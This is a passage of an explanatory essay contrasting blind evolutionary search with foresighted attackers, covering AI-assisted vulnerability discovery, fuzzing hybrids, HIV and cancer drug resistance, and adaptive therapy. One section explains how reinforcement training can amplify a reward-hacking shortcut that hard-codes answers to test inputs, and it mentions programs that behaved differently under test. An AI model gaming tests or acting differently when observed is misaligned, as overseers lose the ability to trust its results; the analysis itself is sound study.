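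Epoch AI's other evidence came from curl, which several AI scanners had already checked. In the spring, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI took this as a sign that earlier models had found everything Mythos Preview could have found. But when Anthropic's scanning service checked curl again in November, it claimed 45 more vulnerabilities, nearly all minor. The spring result therefore doesn't show that curl had no flaws left for a language model to find.

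Epoch AI thinks the clearer improvement is in avoiding false alarms and judging which flaws matter. This reduces the time people spend checking reports, which the price of a run doesn't include. A fuzzer's crash comes with an input that reproduces it, but a language model can describe a flaw that doesn't exist. Carlini and colleagues avoid most of these false reports by making the model produce a crash that AddressSanitizer confirms.

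### Blind selection over informed proposals

People rarely have to choose between the two methods. Five of the seven finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge gave fuzzers the inputs their language models had produced, including inputs that had failed, in case a small random change would make them work. In one of Team Atlanta's examples, an agent built an archive meant to make ZooKeeper write a file outside its permitted folder. The archive had nearly the right structure but didn't work until the fuzzer Jazzer altered it. Seven of Team Atlanta's 54 flaws were found only by combining the two methods. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) describes a similar combination that found 36 of 40 flaws in a benchmark and 41 new ones in projects that OSS-Fuzz was already testing.

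OpenSSF also ran a mixture on its hardest cases, and the mixture found 12 of the 54 flaws that the fuzzer and the agent had both missed. The extra tries may explain some of these finds. The agent succeeded in 63 per cent of its trials but found 80 per cent of the flaws at least once, so running the agent alone again would probably have found a few more.

These mixtures split a search into proposing and selecting. A language model can use what it has learned to propose inputs, while selection depends only on their scores. Selection is then as blind as it is in evolution, but the candidates are much better.

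*Fuzzing with Agents?* (Vikram and Padhye, 2026) shows how far good proposals can replace selection. A coding agent read seven Java programs and, for each one, wrote a generator, which is a small program that produces random but sensible inputs. One of the seven was a compiler for a simple form of Python. Part of its code runs only if the input has a class that inherits from another and redefines one of its methods. Random text would almost never contain such a pair of classes, but a generator can be written to produce them.

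Vikram and Padhye then ran every generator twice, once with coverage-guided selection and once with plain random sampling. Selection made a significant difference on every program with human-written generators, but with the agent's generators it typically added less than 3 per cent to the code covered, which was not significant. The agent's generators also covered significantly more code than the human-written ones on four of the seven programs. But the experiment measured code coverage, not the number of flaws found.

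Using knowledge to favour some inputs makes a search less likely to try others. For example, a generator that writes only valid programs will never test how a compiler handles an invalid one. A fuzzer's blind changes do test this, which may partly explain why OpenSSF's fuzzers found six flaws that the agent missed.

AlphaEvolve divides the work the same way, which explains how its "critical system override" notice could arise. A model trained on a great deal of text can readily propose such a notice, and the evaluator then only has to keep what scores well.

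Reinforcement training of reasoning models also works this way. The model writes several attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Suppose the task is to write a program that passes five tests, and one way to cheat is a 200-character program that recognizes the five test inputs and returns the expected answers. Random typing on a keyboard with 100 characters would produce that program once in 10⁴⁰⁰ tries, or 1,329 bits. A language model that has seen many such shortcuts might write one once in 10,000 attempts, or 13 bits. The model's knowledge supplies almost all of the 1,329 bits, and training easily supplies the remaining 13.

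Whether the shortcut takes over depends on how often the model solves the task honestly. Suppose the model takes the shortcut in 1 of every 10,000 first attempts, and each round of training doubles the odds of a passing attempt relative to a failing one. If the model also solves the task honestly in 20 per cent of first attempts, honest solutions outnumber shortcuts by 2,000 to 1. Training doubles the odds of both, so the ratio stays the same, and shortcuts never exceed about 0.05 per cent of attempts. If the task is too hard to solve honestly, the odds of a shortcut rise from about 1 to 10,000 to about 1.6 to 1 after 14 rounds, and 62 per cent of attempts are then shortcuts.

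Real training is more complicated, because a habit learned on one task can spread to others. The *Rubric Dropout* experiments show the general pattern, though they used judges instead of tests. The templated answers that the weaker judge favored were fluent, well-organized prose, which a language model can produce from the start but random typing never would.

In the simple case, engineers could limit the shortcut without discovering it. They could remove the tasks that the model never solves honestly, or make them easier, so that honest solutions compete with the shortcut on every remaining task.

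## Exploits that need several steps before any pays off

A language model can write a complete cheating program in one attempt, but most blind searches have to build an exploit one change at a time. This works if each change raises the score a little. Some exploits, however, have several parts that bring no benefit until all of them are in place, so selection doesn't favor the first part before the others appear. Biologists call this obstacle a *fitness valley*, where the intermediate steps score the same as the start or lower, although the end point scores higher. If they score the same, the valley is also called a plateau.

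Resistance becomes much rarer with each additional mutation it requires. Suppose, in round numbers, that a virus makes 10¹⁰ copies of itself a day, and each of three particular mutations occurs once in 10⁵ copies. Any given one of the mutations then appears in 100,000 copies a day, while a copy with two of them appears about once a day and a copy with all three about once in 270 years. A drug that one mutation can defeat will therefore meet resistant virus on the first day, but a treatment that only all three can defeat should keep working for the rest of the patient's life.

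This calculation assumes that all three mutations happen in a single copying, but a single mutant's descendants can acquire the other two later. Suppose each mutation reduces its carrier's offspring by 10 per cent and a generation lasts a day. Each kind of single mutant then builds up to about one in 10,000 of the population, and each kind of double mutant to one in 100 million. That gives about 300 double mutants a day, and one in 10⁵ of their copies gains the third mutation, so a triple mutant appears about once a year. The wait depends heavily on how long the single and double mutants survive.

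### Three drugs against HIV

HIV mutates mainly when it infects a cell and copies its RNA into DNA. *Modeling the within-host dynamics of HIV infection* gives a mutation rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ per base, and about two-thirds of these mutations swap one base for another. It estimates that the virus infects about 10⁸ cells a day in a chronically infected patient. Patients produce about 100 times as many virus particles, but most never infect a cell. Zanini, Puller and colleagues (2017) measured a similar rate in untreated patients, 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ per site per day (*In vivo mutation rates and the landscape of fitness costs of HIV-1*).

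At these rates, a particular swap occurs in about one of every 150,000 newly infected cells, or nearly 700 times a day. Two particular swaps occur together about once every seven months, and three about once every 90,000 years. If single and double mutants survive as in the rounded example, the wait for all three falls to about 300 years.

In 1997, the AIDS researcher David Ho concluded from similar figures that treatment with any single drug then available was bound to fail. Such treatment had already been failing in practice. *Understanding patterns of HIV multi-drug resistance* (Feder, Harper and colleagues, 2021) reports that resistance to the first HIV drugs evolved in nearly all treated patients within six months, and sometimes within weeks.

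Giving the drugs one after another doesn't prevent resistance. The first drug suppresses the susceptible virus, and the population that grows back consists of mutants that resist it. Resistance to the second drug then takes only one more mutation, which again appears hundreds of times a day. The waiting times add instead of multiplying, as they do when a program checks a secret number one byte at a time.

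Doctors began treating HIV with three drugs at once in 1995. Each drug alone could shrink the virus population, and a mutation that defeated one gave no protection against the other two, so a virus resistant to only one drug would still die out. *Standing Genetic Variation and the Evolution of Drug Resistance in HIV* notes that people commonly explain the treatment's success by saying that a virus would have to acquire three mutations at the same time.

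*Simultaneous vs Sequential Initiation of Therapy With Indinavir, Zidovudine, and Lamivudine* (Gulick et al., 1998) randomly assigned 97 patients with HIV to start with all three drugs, with indinavir alone, or with the other two. After at least 24 weeks, everyone received all three. Among patients with results at 100 weeks, the virus was below 500 copies per millilitre in 25 of the 32 who had started all three drugs at once, 13 of the 29 who had started with indinavir, and 10 of the 33 who had started with the other two. All the patients had already taken zidovudine for at least six months, so some probably already had virus resistant to it, and starting all three drugs together might have worked even better in patients who had never been treated.

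Even so, resistance to triple therapy has been far more common than the arithmetic predicts. Feder and colleagues re-examined a trial in which 327 people took an early combination of lamivudine, stavudine and nelfinavir. Within two years, 79 of them had resistant virus. The virus resisted one drug in 35 patients, two in 36, and all three in only eight. If resistance required three mutations at once, there should have been no partly resistant virus. Resistance also developed in a regular order. All 35 patients with resistance to a single drug had resistance to lamivudine, and in 35 of the 36 with resistance to two, the second drug was nelfinavir.

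Virus samples from 6,717 other people showed the same step-by-step pattern. The most likely reason is that drug levels are uneven, because drugs leave the body at different speeds, patients miss doses, and some tissues absorb one drug better than another. Where only one drug is strong enough to work, a virus that resists it can multiply, and its descendants need one fewer mutation. The valley exists only where and when all the drugs are working. Feder and colleagues consider this explanation promising but unproven, because no realistic model of three drugs has yet reproduced both how often resistance evolves and in what order.

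### How a population gets across

*The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys* (Weissman, Desai and colleagues, 2009) calculates how long a population takes to cross a fitness valley when offspring inherit all their genes from one parent. In the simplest case, a population of N individuals needs two mutations, each occurring at rate μ. The first mutation reduces its carrier's fitness by a fraction δ, or leaves it unchanged, and the two together raise fitness by a fraction s.

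The population can cross in two ways. The first mutation may spread to everyone by chance, after which the second arises and spreads because it is useful. Alternatively, the second mutation may arise in a small family carrying the first before that family dies out, so the intermediate never has to become common. Biologists call this *stochastic tunnelling*.

Most families descended from a mutant with no advantage die out within a few generations, but about one in T lasts for T generations and grows to about T members, for a total of about T² individuals over its lifetime. Each individual has a chance μ of producing the second mutation, and a new double mutant escapes early extinction with probability about s. A family is therefore likely to produce a surviving double mutant once T² reaches 1/(μs). The chance of lasting that long, and so of tunnelling, is about √(μs). If the first mutation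 is harmful, its family rarely grows beyond 1/δ members, and the chance of tunnelling falls to about μs/δ.

First-step mutants arise Nμ times per generation, so the average wait is 1/(Nμ) divided by the chance of success. For a population of 100,000, a mutation rate of one in a million and a final advantage of 10 per cent, the formulas give these values:

| Cost of the first mutation | Chance that a first-step mutant succeeds | Typical size of a successful family | Average wait in generations |
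|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 3,200 | 3,200 | 32,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 1 million |
| 10% | 1 in 1 million | 10 | 10 million |
| Fatal | 1 in 10 million | None, as both must occur at once | 100 million |

Even if the first mutation is harmless, the successful family makes up only about 3 per cent of the population when the second mutation arises. If the first mutation lowers fitness by 1 per cent, the family makes up 0.1 per cent, and a sample of 100 individuals taken then would usually include none of its members.

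A mid-sized population can take longer to cross than a smaller or larger one. If the first mutation reduces fitness by 1 per cent and the other values are unchanged, a population of 100 takes about 1.8 million generations, because a slightly harmful mutation can still spread through it by chance. A population of 1,000 takes nearly 100 million, because it is too large for the mutation to spread that way and too small to produce many first-step mutants. A population of 100,000 produces more of these mutants and takes one million.

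Ochs and Desai (2015), in *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations*, found a similar pattern when an immediately useful mutation was also available. Medium-sized populations usually took the immediate gain, while smaller and larger ones crossed the valley more often. Large populations do so because they make more tries and keep more failed variants alive at any moment, though an observer might mistake this for foresight.

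How much harder a wider valley is to cross depends on how harmful the intermediates are. If they are all harmless, requiring a third mutation makes each first-step mutant only about 18 times less likely to succeed in this example, provided the population is well above 56,000. If each intermediate reduces fitness by 1 per cent, every extra mutation makes success 10,000 times less likely. Weissman and colleagues checked their formulas for two and three mutations against simulations, with 500 runs per setting. The formulas matched the simulations closely, except for errors of about 30 per cent at one boundary between cases.

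### Jumping a gap in one try

Computer scientists study the same problem with the *Jump function*, which scores strings of n bits. Each additional 1 raises the score until only k zeros remain. Then comes a gap, where further 1s lower the score until the string is all 1s, which scores highest. A search at the edge of the gap must flip the last k zeros together and leave the other bits unchanged.

A simple evolutionary algorithm copies a string, flips each bit with probability 1/n, and keeps the copy if it scores at least as well. *Does Comma Selection Help To Cope With Local Optima* (2020) gives its chance of making the jump in one try as (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × n⁻ᵏ, so the expected number of tries is on the order of nᵏ. For a string of 100 bits, at a fuzzer's speed of 1,000 tries a second, the average waits are:

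| Bits to flip at once | Tries | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 270 | 0.3 seconds |
| 2 | 27,000 | 27 seconds |
| 3 | 2.7 million | 44 minutes |
| 5 | 26 billion | 10 months |
| 10 | 2.5 × 10²⁰ | 8 billion years |

Keeping a larger population doesn't help much. According to *Runtime Analysis of a Heavy-Tailed (1+(λ,λ)) Genetic Algorithm on Jump Functions* (2020), two standard families of algorithm need on the order of nᵏ tries or more to cross a gap of k bits in a string of n bits, whatever their population size. This holds even for the family that discards the parents each round and so sometimes has to accept a worse string. Occasionally flipping many bits at once reduces the number of tries by a factor that grows with k but not with n, so for a gap of fixed width the number still grows as nᵏ.

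Somebody who had read the definition of the Jump function would write down a string of 1s and finish in one try.

### Rewards for the steps in between

The most direct test of whether intermediate rewards matter is the Avida experiment in *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003). Avida is software in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processor time. The researchers wanted programs to evolve EQU, a function that compares two numbers bit by bit and reports where they match. The shortest version they could write by hand took 19 instructions.

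In 50 populations, programs earned extra processor time for the logic function EQU and for eight simpler functions, and 23 of these populations evolved EQU. In another 50 populations, only EQU earned a reward, and none evolved it. This suggests that the success rate without the smaller rewards was below about 6 per cent, compared with 46 per cent with them, though it doesn't prove that EQU was impossible without them.

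The first programs to perform EQU differed from their parents by only one or two mutations, though they depended on many earlier ones. No single simpler function was essential, so EQU could evolve by several routes. Some of the mutations along the way were harmful when they occurred and became useful only later. The rewarded functions were close enough together for mutation to get from one to the next, even when fitness fell slightly on the way.

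A case in living bacteria is harder to interpret. *E. coli* normally can't feed on citrate when oxygen is present. Since 1988, Richard Lenski has kept twelve populations in a medium containing citrate and a little glucose. For over 30,000 generations, none could use the citrate, and then one evolved the ability.

Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) tested whether the ability to use citrate had taken one very rare mutation or an earlier change that made the last step possible. They revived frozen samples from the population's past and let them evolve again. They found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor. Bacteria from generation 20,000 onwards were significantly more likely to evolve the ability, so some earlier mutation had made it more likely. This doesn't settle whether the population crossed a fitness valley. If the earlier mutation spread because it was useful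 for something else, each step was beneficial when it occurred.

The long wait also depended on the conditions. In 2016, Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich grew *E. coli* with citrate as almost its only food, and citrate users evolved repeatedly, some within about 100 generations. In Lenski's flasks, the bacteria received fresh glucose every day, so a slight ability to use citrate would have helped them much less.

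### Faults that do nothing alone

The OpenBSD flaw that Claude Mythos Preview found depended on two faults, neither of which did any harm by itself. When another computer reported which range of bytes had arrived, OpenBSD checked that the end of the range was plausible but didn't check the start. Carlini and colleagues explain that this was normally harmless because reporting bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as reporting bytes 1 to 10. The other fault was that OpenBSD compared positions by subtracting them, which can go wrong only if they are at least half the range of possible numbers apart, and genuine positions never are.

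In a simplified version with smaller numbers, positions run from 0 to 255 and then wrap around to 0, and any difference from 128 to 255 counts as negative. The only gap in the received data starts at position 10, and the last byte reported so far is at 20. A false report then gives its start as 138. Since 138 − 10 is 128, which counts as negative, OpenBSD treats the report as starting before the gap. Since 138 − 20 is 118, it also treats the report as starting after byte 20. No genuine position could satisfy both conditions. The first result makes OpenBSD delete the only gap on its list, and the second makes it attach a new gap to the deleted one, which crashes the machine.

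Fixing either fault would have prevented this. The official patch from OpenBSD (2026) adds the missing check on the start of the range, so OpenBSD now ignores such a report before making the comparisons. heise online's *OpenBSD 7.9* reports that the fix took three lines of code and came out two weeks before Anthropic's announcement.

One badly placed number in the right situation is enough to trigger this flaw, so a search through inputs wouldn't need many steps without reward to reach it. The difficulty is in finding the faults. A test that exposed only the missing check would have caused no failure, so a search that scored tests by crashes would have discarded it. A person reading the code can notice a harmless fault and ask what else it would make possible.

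Attackers use the same kind of reasoning to chain separate vulnerabilities. In the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, a single flaw often allows only one forbidden action, such as reading protected memory or writing to it. Linux places its code and data at random locations, so an attacker who can write to memory doesn't know what he is overwriting. He can use a second flaw that lets him read memory to find the right location first. Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen cases in which Mythos Preview combined two, three or four flaws to take full control of a machine from an ordinary user's account.

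The ability to recognise and save partial progress reduces the protection that layers of defence provide. Suppose a system has three layers, and one try in 100,000 gets past each. A blind search whose only feedback is whether a try got past all three needs about 10¹⁵ tries. An attacker who can study the layers separately needs about 300,000, because he can recognise a way past one layer as useful and save it until he has the other two. HIV evolved resistance in similar steps where uneven drug levels exposed it to one drug at a time.

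Layers of defence still help against an attacker who reasons, if some are very hard to pass. After several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, Mythos Preview had found many flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but the kernel's other defences prevented it from turning any of them into a working remote attack. Carlini and colleagues expect defences to weaken if they work mainly by making an attack tedious, since a language model can get through tedious steps quickly. They expect hard barriers to remain valuable, and they count Linux's random memory locations among these, even though an attacker with a suitable second flaw can get round them.

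### How often the valleys are real

Biologists have several reasons to think valleys are less of an obstacle than they appear. The simplest is that the intermediates may be harmless, or very nearly so, which would let a population drift across. In the example with 100,000 individuals, a fitness disadvantage starts to slow the crossing substantially at about 0.06 per cent, which is far too small to notice in most experiments. Chance differences between individuals with the same genes may also help, since *Evolutionary dynamics under phenotypic uncertainty* finds that such variation speeds up crossing.

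Recombination, which mixes the genes of two parents, can join mutations that arose separately. Suppose two strings are stuck at the edge of a two-bit gap, one with zeros in positions 3 and 8 and the other with zeros in positions 5 and 9. A child that takes each bit at random from either parent has a 1 in 16 chance of being all 1s, while mutation alone succeeds about once in 27,000 tries. The parents must have zeros in different positions, but selection tends to fill a population with near-identical copies. *The Runtime of the Compact Genetic Algorithm on Jump Functions* (2019) describes the gains from recombination as harder to obtain than expected. One fairly standard algorithm needs about nᵏ⁻¹ log n tries instead of nᵏ. More specialised algorithms do much better, and one needs only on the order of n tries for narrow gaps.

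Recombination can also break up a good combination. Weissman, Feldman and Fisher (2010), in *The Rate of Fitness-Valley Crossing in Sexual Populations*, found that the turning point comes when the rate of recombination between the two genes is about equal to the final advantage s. In one of their examples, with 100 million individuals, the best rate made the crossing roughly 20 times faster than no recombination, while a high rate made it roughly 200 times slower. If recombination is frequent and the intermediates are clearly harmful, the wait grows exponentially with population size, so a large population in effect never crosses.

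They conclude from this that a treatment should confront a pathogen with a valley. Similarly, a valley should separate the weakened virus in a vaccine from the dangerous forms it might turn back into. Since large populations can cross many valleys quickly, designers need to estimate how wide and deep a valley has to be.

A changing environment can temporarily remove a fitness valley. In HIV, for example, a mutation that is useless against three drugs together is valuable when only one is at full strength. Change may therefore let a population take one step at a time where a constant environment would require several at once. It doesn't always help, though, because the environment can favour the original type again before the second step occurs.

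The broadest objection is that spaces with many dimensions contain few true valleys, because a type that can't improve in one direction can nearly always improve in another. An HIV genome has about 10,000 bases, each of which can change to three others, so it has about 30,000 single-mutation neighbours. If fitness were completely random, only about one genome in 30,000 would be fitter than all its neighbours.

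However, a search that always moves uphill tends to end up at those rare genomes. If fitness is random, each move to a better neighbour typically divides the share of genomes that are better still by about 2.7. After about ten moves, that share is around one in 30,000, and the search is likely to be stuck. In nature, similar genomes usually have similar fitness, which allows much longer climbs. Weissman and colleagues say that very little is known about which kinds of fitness landscape are typical in nature, so mathematics alone isn't enough to determine how common valleys are.

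Many dimensions provide more ways across a valley. HIV has about 30,000 possible single changes but some 450 million possible pairs, so useful pairs may well outnumber useful single changes. Weissman and colleagues cite a study of the influenza virus in which evolution seemed to favour such combinations. But more routes don't always speed up the crossing in proportion. Having 100 useful second mutations instead of one makes the crossing 100 times faster if the first mutation is harmful, but only about ten times faster if it is harmless.

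*An Extended Jump Functions Benchmark for the Analysis of Randomized Search Heuristics* (2021) describes a variant of the Jump function in which the search gets stuck with several zeros left and must flip some of them at once to reach a better score. Any selection of the right size will do, which can make the wait much shorter. If a 100-bit string has 16 zeros left and six must flip at once, 8,008 selections work. At 1,000 tries a second, the average wait is about four days, compared with about 80 years if only one selection worked.

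## Searching without a model of the defender

An attacker who chains several flaws together has to understand the system. If he also has a model of the people who defend it, he can choose when to attack, hide a capability until it is most useful, feint, give up a gain now for a larger one later, and prepare for a patch that nobody has written yet. Selection has no such model, but it can produce some of the same effects.

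### Effects that look like foresight

Timing is the easiest attacker-like behaviour for selection to produce. If a situation recurs with a detectable sign, selection can favour a trait that the sign switches on. Ofria's programs, which stopped copying themselves only in his test environment, were reacting to the unvarying inputs they received there. But a population can't adapt to a sign it has never met, so it can't prepare for a one-off opportunity the way a thief can when he knows the guards will be away on a particular night.

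Feints have the same limit. A plover that drags its wing as if it were broken draws a fox away from the nest. Selection can favour this display because foxes have repeatedly followed such birds. If foxes learned to ignore it, plovers might go on dragging their wings for generations.

A tumour can have a capability that goes undetected without anything concealing it. In *A Systematic Review of Evidence for the Cost of Therapeutic Resistance*, Kane, Mestas and colleagues (2025) note that cells resistant to a treatment are often present at diagnosis but usually too rare for tests to detect. They take this rarity as a sign that resistance slows growth when there is no drug. Treatment then shrinks the tumour, and doctors notice the resistant cells only after those cells have multiplied, as if somebody had kept them in reserve.

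Selection less easily favours giving up a gain now for a larger one later. Some cancer cells survive treatment by going dormant, but they can't multiply while dormant. Suppose active cells double every day, and every ten days a drug kills all but one in 10,000 of them while sparing dormant cells. The active cells multiply 1,024-fold between treatments, so each cycle leaves only about a tenth as many as before, and the dormant cells' share of the population grows. If the drug comes every 20 days instead, the active cells multiply about a million-fold between treatments, so each cycle leaves roughly 100 times as many as before, and the dormant cells' share shrinks. Selection can therefore favour a sacrifice that has repeatedly led to a larger gain. But in the ten days before the first treatment, dormant cells that began as half the population fall to about one in a thousand, however useful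 dormancy is about to become.

Selection can't anticipate a new defence, but variation sometimes makes up for this. If a tumour has a billion cells and one in ten million happens to carry a mutation that defeats a certain drug, about 100 cells are resistant before treatment starts. An attacker who foresaw the drug could have made all billion cells resistant.

### The doctor moves first

Staňková, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing Cancer Treatment Using Game Theory*, argue that doctors should take advantage of being the only side that can plan, since cancer cells live or die according to present conditions. The doctor also moves first, because resistance brings no benefit until treatment starts. Economists call this a *leader-follower game*, or Stackelberg game. The leader works out how the follower will respond to each possible move and picks the move with the best final result.

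An example with invented scores shows what the leader gains. A doctor can give a drug at full dose continuously or with pauses, and the tumour can consist mostly of sensitive or mostly of resistant cells. Against a sensitive tumour, continuous dosing scores 10 for the patient and dosing with pauses scores 8. Against a resistant tumour, they score 2 and 1. Continuous dosing scores higher in both cases, so a doctor who looks only at the tumour's present state will always choose it. But if continuous dosing makes the tumour resistant and pauses keep it sensitive, continuous dosing ends up scoring 2 and dosing with pauses 8.

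The usual treatment for cancer that has spread is the highest dose the patient can tolerate, repeated until the tumour grows again. Staňková and colleagues say that this gives up both of the doctor's advantages. Because the treatment never changes, cells that adapt to today's dose have also adapted to next month's. And because the doctor changes drugs only after the tumour has progressed, the doctor follows the tumour instead of leading. They compare it to playing rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who mostly plays paper. Scissors is the best choice at first, but if the player never switches, the opponent will eventually play only rock.

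They also suggest probing a tumour with short bursts of different drugs. In their example, a burst of one drug halves the level of a tumour marker in the blood. Once the level has recovered, a burst of a second drug lowers it by 30 per cent. From the two falls, the doctor can estimate how many cells of each type the tumour contains and plan the main treatment. This works because cells can't fake their response, as a spy who suspected a test could.

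### Treat, pause and let the sensitive cells compete

*Adaptive therapy* is the best-tested treatment based on this idea. It is meant for cancers that doctors can't cure but may be able to control. The first trial, at the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida, treated men whose prostate cancer had spread and was growing despite treatment to remove most of their testosterone. The drug, abiraterone, stops tumour cells from making testosterone themselves. Doctors tracked the cancer by measuring PSA, a protein that prostate cells release into the blood. The protocol had four steps:

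1. Give abiraterone at full dose until PSA has fallen to less than half its starting level.
2. Stop the drug. Sensitive cells grow back and compete with resistant ones for space and nutrients.
3. Restart the drug when PSA returns to its starting level.
4. Repeat until the cancer progresses while the patient is taking the drug.

*The Contribution of Evolutionary Game Theory to Understanding and Treating Cancer* points out that a doctor who follows switching rules fixed in advance is not really a player in the game during treatment. The doctors used their foresight earlier, when they designed the rules.

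The pauses help only if sensitive cells can hold resistant ones back. In the trial's mathematical model, the growth rate of the resistant cells is proportional to 1 − (R + aS)/K, where R and S are the numbers of resistant and sensitive cells, K is the number the surroundings can support, and a is how strongly one sensitive cell holds back the resistant cells, compared with one more resistant cell. The resistant population shrinks whenever R + aS is greater than K. When resistant cells are few, this happens if S is more than about half of K for a = 2, or about a sixth of K for a = 6. The model assumes that abiraterone reduces the number of sensitive cells the surroundings can support by 90 per cent, so under continuous treatment their number falls below both thresholds and the resistant cells multiply.

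Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone*, compared the men on adaptive therapy with men at the same hospital who took the drug continuously:

| | Adaptive | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 17 | 16 |
| Median time until the cancer progressed | 33.5 months | 14.3 months |
| Median survival | 58.5 months | 31.3 months |
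| Alive at the time of the report | 7 | 0 |
| Still without progression | 4 | 0 |

The men on adaptive therapy spent an average of 46 per cent of their time off the drug. Zhang and colleagues had guessed before the trial that a was about 2, but the patients' PSA records fitted a value of about 6. In simulations with this value, three or four well-timed cycles nearly eliminated the resistant cells.

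The simulations also suggested that most patients in the adaptive group had received too much treatment. The protocol required a scan before each pause, but scans took place only every three months, so some men stayed on abiraterone for weeks or months after their PSA had halved. Their PSA fell below a tenth of its starting level, and by then they had too few sensitive cells left to hold back the resistant ones. Restarting the drug late, by contrast, did little harm in the simulations.

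### How good the evidence is

The trial was small and not randomized. The men on continuous treatment had qualified for adaptive therapy but chosen the standard dose, and whatever influenced their choice may also have affected how long they lived.

Mistry (2021), in *On the reporting and analysis of a cancer evolutionary adaptive dosing trial*, criticized an interim report on the trial's first 11 patients. The report omitted blood measurements that predict how well men do on abiraterone, so the adaptive group might have been healthier to begin with. It also compared this group, which included only men whose PSA had already halved on the drug, with 546 men in an earlier trial that had no such requirement. Mistry concluded that there was still no evidence that adaptive dosing was better, and that patients should stay on continuous dosing until a randomized trial had tested the adaptive approach.

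*Response to Mistry* (Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021), the trial team's reply, acknowledges that the trial's comparison groups were imperfect. It shows that the two groups at the team's hospital were similar in tumour grade, starting PSA and where the cancer had spread. But the hospital had not routinely measured lactate dehydrogenase, one of the predictors Mistry named, in the men on continuous treatment.

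Time to progression also meant something slightly different in the two groups. If a scan showed that a man's cancer had grown during a pause in adaptive treatment, he could restart abiraterone and stay in the trial. Men on continuous treatment had no pauses, so they didn't have this option. This could have lengthened the adaptive group's time to progression, but it can't explain the difference in survival.

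Zhang and colleagues inferred the number of resistant cells from PSA, assuming that sensitive and resistant cells release about the same amount. Salvioli, Vandelaer and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of tumor composition on the success of adaptive therapy*, point to evidence that different types of prostate cancer cell release different amounts. The near-elimination of resistant cells is therefore a result of the model, and nobody has observed it directly.

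Pausing treatment alone is not enough. According to *Systems biology successes and areas for opportunity in prostate cancer*, earlier trials of intermittent hormone treatment on a fixed schedule found little or no difference from continuous treatment. Zhang and colleagues attribute one of these results to the eight months of unbroken treatment that came first, which killed nearly all the sensitive cells in their simulations. Their explanation fits the theory, but they ran the simulations after the result was known.

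The theory also depends on resistant cells being weaker competitors than sensitive cells when there is no drug. Kane and colleagues reviewed 47 experiments in which the two kinds of cancer cell competed without any drug. The resistant cells lost in 32, won in 13 and tied in two, so in more than a quarter of the experiments, a pause in treatment would have helped the resistant cells. Resistant cells that had altered the drug's target tended to lose, but those that had changed how they process energy and nutrients lost in only two of six experiments.

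A second trial at Moffitt had encouraging results but no comparison group. It treated 16 men at an earlier stage, when their cancer still responded to the removal of testosterone. Zhang (2025), in *Adaptive therapy trials for metastatic prostate cancer*, reports that after a median of six years, the cancer had progressed in fewer than half of them. It progressed early in some men, particularly those whose PSA stayed high after the first round of treatment. A third trial, which opened in January 2025, therefore sets a separate threshold for each patient's pauses in treatment. By that October, it had enrolled 11 of a planned 25 men.

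In *Mathematical Biomarkers of Adaptive Therapy Outcomes in Prostate Cancer*, Gallagher, Strobl and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which patients benefit from adaptive therapy. They fitted a model of competing cells to data from the first treatment cycle of 53 men in two earlier trials. Among the 40 whose cancer still responded to the removal of testosterone, a higher model score was associated with a longer time to progression. Every patient had received treatment with breaks, so the study can't show whether they did better than they would have on continuous treatment.

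ANZadapt, a randomized trial in Australia, New Zealand and the Netherlands, should answer that question. It compares adaptive with continuous use of abiraterone or a similar drug, enzalutamide. Its planned size is 168 people, according to Icon Cancer Centre's *ANZadapt*. ANZUP, the group that runs the trial, lists it as in follow-up on its own page, *ANZadapt*, and gives no results yet.

### Making resistance a trap

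Doctors can also use a cancer's resistance to one drug against it. In *collateral sensitivity*, a change that protects cells from one drug makes them more vulnerable to another. The doctor gives the first drug, lets the resistant cells take over, and then gives the second. Staňková and colleagues call this a double bind or a "sucker's gambit".

They give two examples from patients. Prostate cancers often survive the removal of testosterone by making far more of the receptors that detect it and related hormones. Doctors can then flood the tumour with these hormones, which harms some of the cells and brings the number of receptors back to normal, so that removing testosterone works again. In the other, small cell lung cancers that had become resistant to an immunotherapy later responded much better to chemotherapy. *The Promising Connection Between Data Science and Evolutionary Theory in Oncology*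 describes a laboratory case. As one type of leukaemia evolved resistance to the standard drugs against its main faulty protein, it became sensitive to other drugs that block the same protein.

Resistance to the first drug leaves cells vulnerable to the second. An opponent who knew the second drug was coming would avoid becoming resistant to the first, even at some loss. Selection always favors the resistant cells, because they gain an advantage as soon as the first drug arrives. Three-drug treatment for HIV exploits the same lack of foresight by making the first step toward resistance useless on its own.

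The trap fails if cells have another way to resist the first drug. Suppose 1,000 cells in a tumour survive the first drug through a change that makes them vulnerable to the second, and ten survive through a change that doesn't. Even if the second drug kills all 1,000, the other ten can rebuild the tumour. Zhang and colleagues note that attempts to block one well-known resistance mechanism, a pump that removes drugs from cells, have helped patients little or not at all, which suggests that tumours usually have several mechanisms available.

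### An opponent that answers every patch

Selection has no foresight, but that gives defenders little protection if they don't use their own. All 16 men who took abiraterone continuously responded well at first, with their PSA falling by more than half. Their prostate cancer eventually progressed in all of them, even though no cancer cell had any information about how the drug works.

A burglar may lose heart after trying 100 locked doors, or decide that a well-guarded building isn't worth the trouble. Selection can't be discouraged or bluffed, and it continues as long as the population survives and varies. It also needs no theory of the defence, so secrecy doesn't help much. A pesticide selects for resistant insects just as well whether its formula is secret or published.

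Farmers have dealt with pesticide resistance for decades. Staňková and colleagues describe the resistance management plans that come with many pesticides, often because the law requires them. These plans identify how pests are likely to become resistant, provide for monitoring of resistant populations, and almost always recommend using less of the pesticide. Using less can keep a pesticide effective for longer because each application gives resistant insects an advantage over the rest. Locking fewer doors would have no such benefit against a burglar.

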